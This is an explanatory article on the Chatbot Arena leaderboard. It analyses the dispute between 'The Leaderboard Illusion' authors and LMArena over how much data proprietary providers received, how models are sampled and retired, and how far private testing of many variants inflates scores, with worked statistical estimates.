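# How much Chatbot Arena data proprietary AI companies received, and what it does to the rankings

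## How Chatbot Arena works and what the two sides say about it

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into a ranking. LMSYS, a collaboration of researchers at UC Berkeley and four other universities, launched the site in May 2023. LMArena, a company that grew out of the project, now runs it and has shortened the name to Arena.

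Most tests of language models use fixed questions. These end up on the internet, where models train on them, and a high score then proves little. Chatbot Arena addresses this problem by having visitors supply new prompts every day. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, and the leading laboratories all used the ranking.

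AI companies can also use the votes to build their next models, because each vote records what a real person asked and which of two answers that person preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data the site had produced, and argued that this and other advantages distort the ranking. LMArena disputed much of the paper. Judging the dispute requires knowing what happens to a prompt after a visitor submits it.

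### From a vote to a score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a prompt, such as a request for a short poem about a lighthouse. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, as the leaderboard's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes. If a model gives away its identity in its answer, LMArena discards the vote. Each of these comparisons is called a battle and has two model slots. Singh and colleagues measure the data a company has received by its share of the slots across all battles.

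Counting wins would be a poor way to use these votes, since a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that infers the strength of each competitor from the results of paired comparisons. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

The probability that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, and it is one half when the strengths are equal. The strengths can't be observed directly, so the fitting procedure looks for the values that make all the recorded votes together most probable.

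The raw strengths are small numbers around zero, and for display LMArena rescales them to look like chess ratings:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × strength

In a technical post, Arena, as the operator now calls itself, mentions only the 400 and the 1000 and describes the rescaling as "purely cosmetic". The ln 10 is needed when the strengths are in natural-logarithm units, as in the formula above. It makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one, the convention in chess.

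A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57 battles in a hundred, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Undoing the rescaling gives a difference in strength of 50 × ln 10 / 400, or about 0.288, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.571. A 10-point lead means 51.4 wins in a hundred, and a 100-point lead means 64. The lead that decides first place is often too small for a single user to notice.

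The scores are fitted so that each model's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts across all its opponents. Suppose A led B by 50 points before the lighthouse poem. The formula gave A a 57% chance of winning, or 0.57 of an expected win. A vote for A counts as a full win, 0.43 more than expected, so the next fit raises A a little and lowers B a little to make the totals match again. A vote for B would move both scores further, in the other direction, because that result was less likely. Other models that have fought A or B also shift very slightly, because the fit has changed its estimates of their opponents' strength.

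Chatbot Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game without revisiting earlier games. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced the switch to Bradley-Terry, reports that the Elo ratings varied considerably. For a time, the organisers steadied them by shuffling the record of battles into 1,000 different orders and computing Elo scores from each. Bradley-Terry makes the shuffling unnecessary because the order of battles doesn't affect the fit. It also suits language models better, since a fixed version of a model doesn't improve with practice as a chess player does. The code that Arena has since released for its current leaderboards can fit a Bradley-Terry model.

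Every score has a margin of error. By a rough calculation, a model with 3,000 battles against opponents of about equal strength has a margin of about 12 points either way at the 95% level. A later post on the Arena site explains that LMArena now accounts for this by showing a "rank spread" beside each model's rank by score. The spread gives the best and worst positions the model could hold, given every model's margin of error.

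Bradley-Terry is useful because it can compare models that have never been paired. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, then A leads C by 100 and should win 64% of their battles. Singh and colleagues list three conditions for this inference, and much of the statistical case against the leaderboard is that LMArena's practices break them. The recorded battles must be an unbiased sample of what each model can do. The kind of task must stay the same over the period that the fit covers. And a chain of battles must link every model to every other, or the table will contain separate groups whose scores can't be compared.

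### What a provider gets from a battle

A model's provider, the company or laboratory behind it, can learn from a battle in several ways, depending largely on whose computers run the model.

Many providers serve their own models. When one of these models is in a battle, Chatbot Arena sends the user's prompt to the provider's API, the interface through which programs call a model, and the provider can keep it. The provider therefore sees every prompt from every battle its models take part in. The request does not include the rival model's answer or the user's vote, which has not yet been cast.

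A provider whose model runs on someone else's machines gets no such stream, but it can ask LMArena for data. Under the policy that LMSYS published in March 2024 and updated that May, providers may request early access to battles involving their models to help improve them. For a model still in testing, the organisers share the rating and up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues describe 20% as the limit for such requests in general. The data includes the answers and votes as well as the prompts, though the organisers may hide the opponent's name, and they remove users' personal details before sharing the data.

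Anyone can also use the public releases. The same policy commits LMSYS to periodically publishing 20% of the vote data, with prompts, answers and votes. LMSYS held back the rest to reduce the risk that developers would fit their models to the test. But the public releases have contained less than the policy suggests. Singh and colleagues assembled about two million publicly released battles from April 2023 to August 2024, and about 90% of them included no prompts or answers, only the names of the two models, the winner, and labels for language and type of task.

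Cohere, the Canadian AI company where most of the paper's authors work, used both of the private routes. It requested and received 43,729 battles from March 2024 to March 2025. Through its own API, it collected 567,319 entries between November 2024 and April 2025, about thirteen times as many in half the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover partly different models and the API figure includes blank records and multi-turn conversations. A prompt is also less useful without a vote attached. Still, the API is the better source for predicting what Chatbot Arena visitors will ask next month.

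Singh and colleagues compare providers partly by the licences of their models, which they sort into three groups. Providers of proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, do not release the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine a model's output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, but the licence restricts their use. An open-source model has a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, that lets people use, alter and redistribute it with few restrictions.

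These are groups of models rather than companies, so Google appears in two of them. The groups also don't correspond exactly to the ways companies get the data. Cohere, for example, releases the weights of its Command and Aya models but serves them through its own API, where it sees all the prompts sent to them. The paper separates open-weight from open-source models, while LMArena uses "open models" for both, which explains some of the apparent disagreement over how the data was divided.

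### The dispute and the parties to it

The paper began as a complaint about Cohere's own treatment. In October 2024 the company submitted a model called Aya Expanse, and its researchers thought the site was showing it to visitors noticeably less often than proprietary models. They wrote to the organisers in November and learned in the conversations that followed that some providers were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once, under code names. In December the organisers published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate, which Singh and colleagues believe their questions partly prompted. They still saw disparities, and from January to March 2025 they used an automated script to collect 5,864 battles from the site, asking the anonymous models who they were.

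The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out in April 2025. LMArena responded with a list of factual objections and some promised changes, and said it was working with the authors to amend the claims. One objection was that the paper left out the margins of error for scores from the authors' own tests on the site; the revised version of May 2025 includes them. The paper then appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The abstract of that version no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI, but it repeats the earlier estimates unchanged.

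Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and would gain if LMArena adopted the paper's recommendations on sampling and private testing. A ninth author works at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models in the ranking. The authors disclose that some of them had submitted models and that this experience led to the study.

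LMArena's commercial interests have grown since the exchange. In 2024 LMSYS wrote that Chatbot Arena was funded only by unconditional donations of money and computing credits. The project became a company in April 2025, the month the paper appeared. In September 2025, as Constantin reports, it began selling detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and by June 2026 these sales brought in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. This income depends on how much customers use the service, and some of those customers are the laboratories whose models LMArena ranks. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion at the start of 2026, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, and at $3.1 billion by October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a notice on the investment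 site HedgeCo.Net.

None of this shows who is right, but it is a reason to prefer claims that an outsider can check. LMArena has the complete record of battles, whereas Singh and colleagues had to work from published counts, Cohere's own data and what their script could collect.

Singh and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena is a community resource that mostly benefits a few companies. The public supplies prompts and judgements for free. They say the organisers show proprietary models more often, retire them less often, and have let a few favoured providers test many versions in private and publish only the best result. They argue that these providers accumulate data that others lack and can tune their models to what does well on the site, so the ranking comes to measure skill at Chatbot Arena more than general quality. They blame both coordination among a handful of providers and LMArena's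 preferential policies, and say that leading laboratories appear to have gamed the scores deliberately. They are milder towards the organisers, saying that many of the problems may have built up gradually through successive concessions to large providers. They think the organisers could fix these problems by publishing every score, capping the number of private versions, sampling and retiring models evenhandedly, and disclosing which models have been removed.

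LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* presents the same practices as ordinary. LMArena says that the rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many versions as the site has room for. It says large laboratories submit more because they build more, and that the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. LMArena argues that private testing helps providers find out which of their models people prefer, and that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. It also argues that a substantial rise in score has to come from a substantially better model. LMArena conceded that some of its rules needed to be clearer. Its policy as of May 2024 allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models but did not say how many versions a provider could test at once,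 and LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several.

A third proposal came from outside both camps within days. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) accepts that unequal access to the data is unfair but doubts that capping how much data each provider may collect would fix it, since companies that already have a lot of data would keep it. Dominguez-Olmedo instead proposes that LMArena release all of the data to everyone.

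## How the data was divided among providers

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models filled 20.4% of all model slots on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, and Google's filled 19.2%. Anthropic had about 12% and Meta about 11%, for a total of 62.8% among the four largest providers. The Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley had less than 1% combined.

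By licence, 61.4% of the slots went to proprietary models, 29.7% to 83 open-weight models and 8.9% to 41 open-source models. The four largest companies had a share close to that of the proprietary models, but the two groups overlap only partly because Meta's Llama models are open-weight. Meta alone had more slots than all the open-source models together. The proprietary share rose from 54.3% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70.1% in the last quarter.

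### How the estimate works

The public leaderboard tables list how many battles each model has fought. Singh and colleagues gathered the tables from January 2024 to April 2025, about 14,300 records covering 243 models, and calculated each provider's share of the battles. They then applied these shares to the site's total of roughly three million votes, or about six million calls to models. This gives 1.24 million calls for OpenAI and 1.17 million for Google.

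This method measures how often a provider's models appeared. It doesn't show what a company stored or trained on, which nobody outside the companies has observed. The data was probably divided more unevenly than the appearances, because providers don't automatically receive the prompts when their models run on other companies' machines. Most models run this way have public weights.

Six million is also too low as a count of the prompts that reached providers, because a visitor who leaves without voting has still sent a prompt to two models. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025), the site had served tens of millions of pairings across all its leaderboards but received only about three million votes. Cohere's figures suggest how large the difference might be. The method gives Cohere about 206,000 slots for the whole period, but its API logs from the last six months alone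 contain nearly that many conversations, even after Singh and colleagues reduced them to 197,217 single-turn ones. The percentages can still be about right if visitors abandon battles equally often whichever models are answering.

A more serious problem with the percentages is that the public tables appear to leave out battles involving private variants, the unreleased versions that providers test under code names. On 31 January 2025, the script used by Singh and colleagues recorded 152 battles, which have 304 slots. Two unreleased Google models, "enigma" and "goblin", filled 88 of them, or 29%. On 12 March, three unreleased Meta models filled 59 of 304, or 19%. These were peak days for these models, so they don't represent the whole period, but they suggest that the estimate is too low for companies that test heavily.

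LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models by April 2025. At the time, it announced the score of a model it had tested before release after 2,000 votes. If each test had drawn that many votes, the tests would have filled about 600,000 slots, a tenth of the estimated total. This is a guess at the order of magnitude, because the 300 include tests on other leaderboards, such as those for images, and providers may have withdrawn some models early.

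### Prompts per provider and battles per model

A provider receives a larger share of the prompts than of the slots, because each prompt fills two slots. A provider with 20% of the slots appears in 40% of battles if its models never meet each other. If the site pairs models at random, both slots go to other providers in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of battles, and the provider receives the prompt in the other 36%. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, OpenAI and Google each received more than a third of the prompts that led to a vote. Singh and colleagues at one point describe the 20.4% and 19.2% as shares of all test prompts, which understates their finding.

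"The Leaderboard Illusion" also doesn't calculate the number of slots per model in each group. Of the 243 models, 83 are open-weight and 41 are open-source, which leaves 119 proprietary ones.

| Licence group | Models | Share of slots | Average slots per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 31,000 |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 21,500 |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 13,000 |
| Both open groups | 124 | 38.6% | 18,700 |

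Proprietary models had about twice as many slots as open-weight models. Half of that gap arises because there were 1.43 times as many proprietary models, and half because each had, on average, 1.44 times as many slots. Proprietary models had nearly seven times as many slots as open-source models, with 2.9 times as many models and 2.4 times as many slots per model. Open-weight and open-source models together slightly outnumbered proprietary models, so the whole gap between proprietary and open models comes from the average proprietary model having 66% more slots.

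The extra battles do little to make the ranking more accurate. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of battles. By the formula Singh and colleagues use, it is about 6 points at 13,000 battles and 4 points at 31,000. An average open-source model therefore had a well-measured score, but its provider received fewer prompts than proprietary providers did.

### The dispute over 8.8% and 40.9%

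LMArena objected that the paper put open-source models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when official statistics showed open models at 40.9%. It said the calculation had missed open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

In the revised paper, at least, Singh and colleagues do count those models, under a separate heading. Their open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%, which is 2.3 points below LMArena's figure of 40.9%. The gap could come from a difference in dates or in sorting, since Singh and colleagues put models with no stated licence, or with a licence marked "Other", in the proprietary group. The two sides therefore nearly agree on the count, but they disagree about whether a model with a restrictive licence is open. LMArena's figure does not rebut the complaint about battles per model, because 40.9% is still a small share for a group that contains half the models.

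This agreement depends on LMArena having counted slots, which it almost certainly did, although its wording is unclear. LMArena wrote of "nearly 41% of battles involving an open model". With random pairing, open models would need only 23% of the slots to appear in 41% of battles, and with 38.6% of the slots they would appear in 62%. The paper's counts come from LMArena's own tables, so if LMArena literally meant battles, its statement would contradict its own data.

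### How often the site shows each model

The average number of battles per model depends on how long the site shows a model and on the model's sampling rate, the percentage of a day's battles in which it appears. With 40 models in rotation, an even draw would give each a sampling rate of 5%.

Singh and colleagues compare providers by the highest sampling rate any of their models reached on a single day between January and March 2025. Google and OpenAI both peaked at 34%, xAI at 22%, Meta at 18% and Cohere at 11%. The Allen Institute for AI and the start-up Reka peaked at just over 3%.

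The tenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates is uncertain because each rate comes from a single day, on which the script recorded between 100 and about 200 battles. OpenAI's peak is 34 battles out of 100, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Reka's is 5 out of 151, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 8%. Using each provider's highest daily rate also favours large providers, because a company with 25 models in rotation has more chances of an unusually high day than a company with one.

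But chance can't explain the whole difference. A model with a true rate of 10% would almost never appear in 52 of 152 battles, as Google's "enigma" did. Comparing models on the same day also avoids some of the problems with comparing maxima. On 19 March 2025, the script recorded 151 battles. An unreleased Meta model called "gaia" was in 27 of them, and OLMo 2 32B, which the Allen Institute for AI had released that month, was in 5.

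LMArena openly favours the best models and says that the biggest laboratories often have several of them. In a post introducing the site to newcomers, it says it also shows new models more often so that their scores settle quickly. This fits the two highest peaks. "Enigma" was unreleased, and OpenAI's peak belongs to a preview of GPT-4.5, on the day after the date in the model's name. Some models with public weights also did well, such as DeepSeek-V3, which reached 13%. But being new was not enough to get a model many battles. OLMo 2 32B was also new, as was the unreleased Reka model behind that company's 3.3%.

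Singh and colleagues would prefer a rule from the leaderboard's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena*, which picks pairs of models according to how much another battle would reduce the uncertainty about them. If a pair has fought *n* battles and the estimated variance of its win rate is *v*, its chance of being drawn is proportional to

√(*v* / *n*) − √(*v* / (*n* + 1))

This is how much one more battle would reduce the error. It falls quickly as battles accumulate, so a pair with 100 battles is about 31 times as likely to be chosen as a pair with 1,000 battles and the same variance. The rule would favour new models, as LMArena does, but it would not favour leading models once their scores are well established. LMArena justifies showing leading models more often by saying that visitors enjoy them, and the resulting prompts go to the providers that are already ahead.

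Singh and colleagues say they have seen no evidence that LMArena uses this rule. They overstate their case when they also call the observed rates inconsistent with the site's stated policy. They report in an appendix that the policy gave extra weight to new models and that the site also gave extra weight to the top ten. Those rules allowed high rates for GPT-4.5, but the low rate for a new model like OLMo 2 32B is harder to reconcile with them.

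### How long models stay in rotation

A provider gets no more prompts through a model that stops appearing in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The site's code listed only 47 models as retired.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes all 205 removed models as silently removed, but the breakdown in its appendix implies that about 38 of them were on the official list, leaving about 167 that were removed without notice. The lower number also agrees with the paper's statement that 64% of the silently removed models were open-weight or open-source, and it is still more than two thirds of all the models.

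The overall removal rates were 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source models. Based on the appendix, the last two figures appear to be swapped, but this makes little difference. One proprietary model in five was still active, compared with roughly one open model in nine. Of the 38 models still in regular use, about 24 were proprietary.

By then, LMArena had widened its grounds for retiring a model. In May 2024 LMSYS had said only that it might remove models a month after they became unavailable. Under the later policy that Singh and colleagues quote, LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three providers offered something strictly better at the same price or less. They object that it is unclear whether one condition is enough, that "series" is undefined, and that the price of an open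 model depends on who hosts it. They also found that some of the models that had disappeared did not meet the conditions.

Many of the silent removals may be a side effect of the sampling rules, without anyone having decided to retire a model. The site gets a limited number of votes each day. If new and leading models get extra weight, fewer votes are left for the rest, and an old model's sampling rate can fall to almost zero. Singh and colleagues point out that private variants count as new, so each additional one takes battles away from public models. If this explanation is right, a fairer list of retirements would not fix the silent removals.

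LMArena did not contest the count in its response. It promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the ones it has retired.

### How private variants add to the data

A provider can also get more data by entering more models. Cohere tried this in early 2025 as part of the study. Singh and colleagues report that its share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three. They don't explain how they calculated these percentages, but results from their script give the figures some support. On 11 March, three Cohere variants made 41 appearances in 150 battles, so they may have received as many as 27% of that day's prompts.

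The experiment shows that the volume of data grows roughly in line with the number of variants, which the paper criticizes. It also shows that a company with 3% of the slots over the whole period could get a far larger share by asking to test more models, which supports LMArena's claim that private testing is open to anyone. Providers without several candidate models to test, or without their own API to collect the prompts, would gain much less.

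### What has changed since

LMArena revised its rules within months of the dispute. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a public list records the models retired from battles as of 15 June 2025. LMArena also promised in the policy to release, from 1 July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the names of the models. Releasing the votes makes the ranking reproducible, but it doesn't give providers equal access to prompts. LMArena said only that it might share some prompts, where users had agreed.

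In the same 2025 revision, LMArena removed a promise about private data. LMSYS had promised in 2024 to later release publicly any data it gave to a provider, so the provider's only advantage would be getting the data earlier.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further in the same direction. It provides for sharing conversation data with providers when they test unreleased models, and it no longer includes the 20% limit. It describes the public releases as "a fraction of the data" and does not repeat the commitment to publish every vote, though it maintains that anyone can audit the leaderboard using the public data. It also replaces the numerical conditions for retiring models with examples, such as a newer model in the same series.

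The 2026 policy is more explicit about sampling than its predecessors. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% must be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore fill up to 40% of all slots. Arena says that public models typically have equal chances of being drawn, with adjustments such as more battles for new or leading models. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the adjustments but no longer gives an example of which models benefit.

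According to both versions, the score calculation reweights votes so that how often the site shows a model does not bias its score. Even if the reweighting works as described, it does not affect who receives the prompts.

The estimates of 20.4% and 19.2% cover only the period up to April 2025, before all these changes. The votes that LMArena promised to release from July 2025 would make it possible to recalculate the shares for public models, since each record lists both competitors. They would not be enough to determine the share of the heaviest testers, because LMArena labels models that have never been on the leaderboard as "anonymous".

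## Whether private testing inflates scores

A company that privately tests several unreleased versions of a model gets a score for each, as well as users' prompts, and can release the version that scored best. Chatbot Arena then lists only that version's score. Singh and colleagues call this a best-of-N strategy and consider it the most urgent problem to fix. How much it raises a score depends on how many versions the company tests, how many votes each one receives and how much the versions differ in quality.

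### How many variants companies tested

Singh and colleagues counted private variants using the script that collected their 5,864 battles from January to March 2025. The script asked the models who had trained them, and the researchers used the answers to assign each variant to a company. To avoid affecting the ranking, the script then asked a question any model can answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

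The script found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon, 4 from Cohere, 2 from OpenAI, 1 from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. About 500 more battles on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image tasks revealed another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

These counts depend on the models' answers about who made them, which are not always reliable. LMArena was testing its own routers, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, and their answers named OpenAI or Google as the developer. The researchers recognised the routers by their code names. Another company's model built on Meta's Llama would have been harder to detect, because it might well identify itself as Llama. The evidence for seven of Meta's 27 variants, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", consists of 18 answers in total, with only one answer each for two of them. The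 counts may also be too low, because 14 private models never identified their maker and the script could easily have missed variants that appeared rarely. LMArena did not dispute the counts in its response.

The period was also short and ended just before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta's figure is probably a peak. Singh and colleagues say that all 27 variants were active in a single month, March, but their records show two of them in battles in February. They suspect that private testing of multiple versions began earlier. In November 2024, Google took first place, lost it to OpenAI six days later and regained it the next day with another model. The researchers think this was unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once. Meta did not necessarily choose one model out of 27, because some variants may have been successive drafts or candidates for different releases.

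To support its claim that private testing was open to everyone, LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that a provider could get several tests by asking, but weaker evidence that providers knew they could ask, because Cohere had never used private testing before the paper's experiments began and the published policy did not mention multiple variants. LMArena also decides who gets a test when capacity is short.

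### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, a version of its Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena. This version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not available to download, and Meta had customized it to appeal to human voters. In a statement reposted in Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules. The downloadable version scored significantly worse, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

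More votes would not have corrected this error, because visitors really did prefer the experimental version. The problem was that the leaderboard listed its score under the name of a model the public could not get. The episode also shows that tuning can place two versions of the same model far apart on the leaderboard. To address the mismatch, Arena's current policy requires providers that launch a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ.

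### The best of many identical copies

Suppose that a provider submits many copies of the same model. Their scores will still differ, because each comes from a limited number of votes. For a model that has received *n* votes against opponents of equal strength, the standard deviation of this noise is

noise = (400 / ln 10) × 2 / √*n* ≈ 347 / √*n*

At 3,000 votes, the noise in a model's score is 6.3 points. Among copies of the same model, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky, and the more copies there are, the luckier it is likely to be. Singh and colleagues estimate the average boost from this luck by multiplying the noise by √(2 ln *N*), where *N* is the number of copies. For 50 copies, this gives 17.7 points.

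That formula is an upper limit, and the true average approaches it only slowly as *N* grows. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, while the formula gives 2.80. Using the exact average therefore gives about 14 points, a figure that is not in the paper. LMArena's analysis gives about 11. Ties may account for the difference, since they add less noise than wins and losses. If a third of the battles ended in ties, the 14 points would fall to about 12. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also uses the exact average to estimate the gain from repeated submission to Chatbot Arena.

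Such gains are large enough to change a model's rank, though LMArena calls them minimal. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-place model won only 58% of its battles against the 20th-place model. That corresponds to a lead of 56 points, or an average of about 3 points between neighbouring models, so a gain of 11 points could move a model up three or four places.

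Hays and colleagues also simulated the effect of submitting copies of a model. They treated the scores published on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, added between one and five copies of a model, and generated artificial votes. Some models rose seven places or more when just one copy was added. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had been compared fewer times. All the copies in the simulation were public, so it measures the benefit of an extra chance at a high score and doesn't cover private testing.

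*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting any set of models by score favours those whose scores were raised by lucky errors, even if every provider submits one model once. Private testing adds to this luck for the providers that use it.

### The best of many different variants

Real variants differ in their training data, their settings or the random numbers that started the training, and visitors like some of them better than others. In an example where the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of about 56 points for the best of 50. This figure includes only the real differences between variants. Their formula also requires adding the noise, which would raise the gain to 59 points.

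The exact calculation again gives a lower figure. Together, the real differences between variants and the noise have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and 2.25 times that is 47. If we divide this gain in proportion to the two variances, 400 for the real differences and 40 for the noise, about 43 points come from having found a variant that visitors like better and about 4 from luck.

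The same arithmetic, with 3,000 votes per variant, gives these average gains for other numbers of variants:

| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical (all luck) | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Part due to a better-liked variant | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Luck matters less when the variants differ, because the winner then usually wins on merit.

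The total depends mostly on the assumed spread of 20 points, and the first version of the paper assumed a much larger one. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. LMArena correctly objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the authors' choice of variance determined the result. An appendix in the revised paper puts the gain at 50 points for 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. The summary box at the start of the section on private testing still gives the old figure of 100 points for ten variants.

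The alternative simulation in LMArena's note has the opposite fault. It uses identical submissions, so it measures only luck and leaves out real differences between submissions. Singh and colleagues respond to this in the same appendix, where they work through both cases and call the case with identical submissions less practical. In their NeurIPS slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues still present private testing as their first finding, but they no longer state a gain in points.

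On some leaderboards, similarity between variants can also reduce how much a provider gains from luck. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied tests with fixed questions, where variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. The more their errors coincide, the less a provider gains by trying again. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants called for the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. This effect is probably smaller on Chatbot Arena, where each variant answers different prompts from different people. There, similarity reduces the gain mainly by narrowing the spread of the variants' true scores.

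### Whether the gain is a bias

Singh and colleagues call the entire gain selection bias because they compare the published score with the average of all the variants. LMArena in effect compares it with the score that the released variant would get from an unlimited number of votes. In the example with 50 variants, the published score is 4 points too high by LMArena's comparison, and fresh votes will remove that error. The gain over the average is 45 points however many votes come in, because even if unlimited votes identified the best of the 50 exactly, that variant would still be 45 points above the average.

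Both calculations are sound, but the paper goes too far in saying that best-of-N selection systematically violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling. The proof concerns the highest of several noisy estimates, so it applies to the votes the provider used to choose which variant to release, but not to votes cast after the release, which are an ordinary sample of what visitors think of the released model.

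The lasting advantage comes from being able to choose among variants. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with two families of models, A and B. Family A is weaker on average, but it ends up ahead because its provider tests many variants while B's provider submits only one. Suppose that A's average is 20 points lower than B's and that A's provider picks the best of ten variants. By the table, the chosen variant is really about 29 points better than A's average, which puts it about 9 points above a typical member of B, and visitors do prefer it. But B's provider may have had an even better variant without knowing which one it was.

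The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because a provider without private testing would use its own evaluations to choose a model rather than choosing at random. If those evaluations had a correlation of 0.5 with the preferences of Chatbot Arena's visitors, the provider would gain about 22 of the 43 points by using them, and private testing would add only the remaining 21.

The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that LMArena denies that private testing biases the leaderboard. LMArena also said that its policy stops providers from simply reporting their highest test score, because it publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that this doesn't address the complaint, because a provider that sees all the scores first can choose to release the highest-scoring model.

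If visitors' preferences are a good guide to general quality, and every provider can test as many variants as it likes, then private testing mostly leads to better models with accurate scores. Calling it a bias means rejecting one of those conditions. The next section covers the first. On the second, there is strong evidence that providers used private testing unequally, but less evidence that LMArena gave them unequal access to it. Singh and colleagues do not name any provider whose request LMArena turned down.

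### The tests with Aya Vision

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that accepts images, to the real site without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers used only two copies to limit the demand on volunteers' time.

LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. It gave the scores as 1069, with a margin of 27 points, and 1054, with a margin of about 20. The combined margin for the difference between the scores is about 34 points, twice the observed gap of 15 to 17. Two identical copies measured this imprecisely would differ by about 14 points on average, so the gap is about what chance predicts. LMArena is right that the gap does not indicate a fault in the scoring. It is still an example of the luck that a provider could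 exploit, but an exaggerated one, because the margins correspond to only about 600 and 1,200 votes. With 3,000 votes each, the average gap would be 7 points.

The other test compared two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena's response gives no margins of error for this pair. If they were as wide as those for the smaller model, the two ranges would again overlap, but the 38-point difference would still slightly exceed its own margin of error, 34 points. The overlap would therefore not be enough to dismiss the result, which probably reflects a real difference in what visitors liked.

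The second test also gives a rough check on the assumed spreads. Two variants from a family with a standard deviation of 20 points would differ by about 24 points on average, including noise. The average difference would be about 30 points with the revised simulation's spread and about 73 with the original's. The observed difference of 38 points is closer to the two lower figures, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish the spread.

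### Preliminary scores and fresh votes

Before the dispute, LMArena required 2,000 votes to announce a score, and all of them could come from private testing. A variant's first published score could therefore be based on the same votes that helped the provider choose it. In the worst case, where a provider tested 50 identical copies of a model, that score would be about 17 points too high.

In its response, LMArena promised to mark the scores of privately tested models as "provisional" until they had received another 2,000 votes after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Based on counts from early 2025, the rule could have covered Meta but not Google, which had exactly ten variants. Among ten identical copies of a model, the highest score would still have been about 12 points too high at 2,000 votes.

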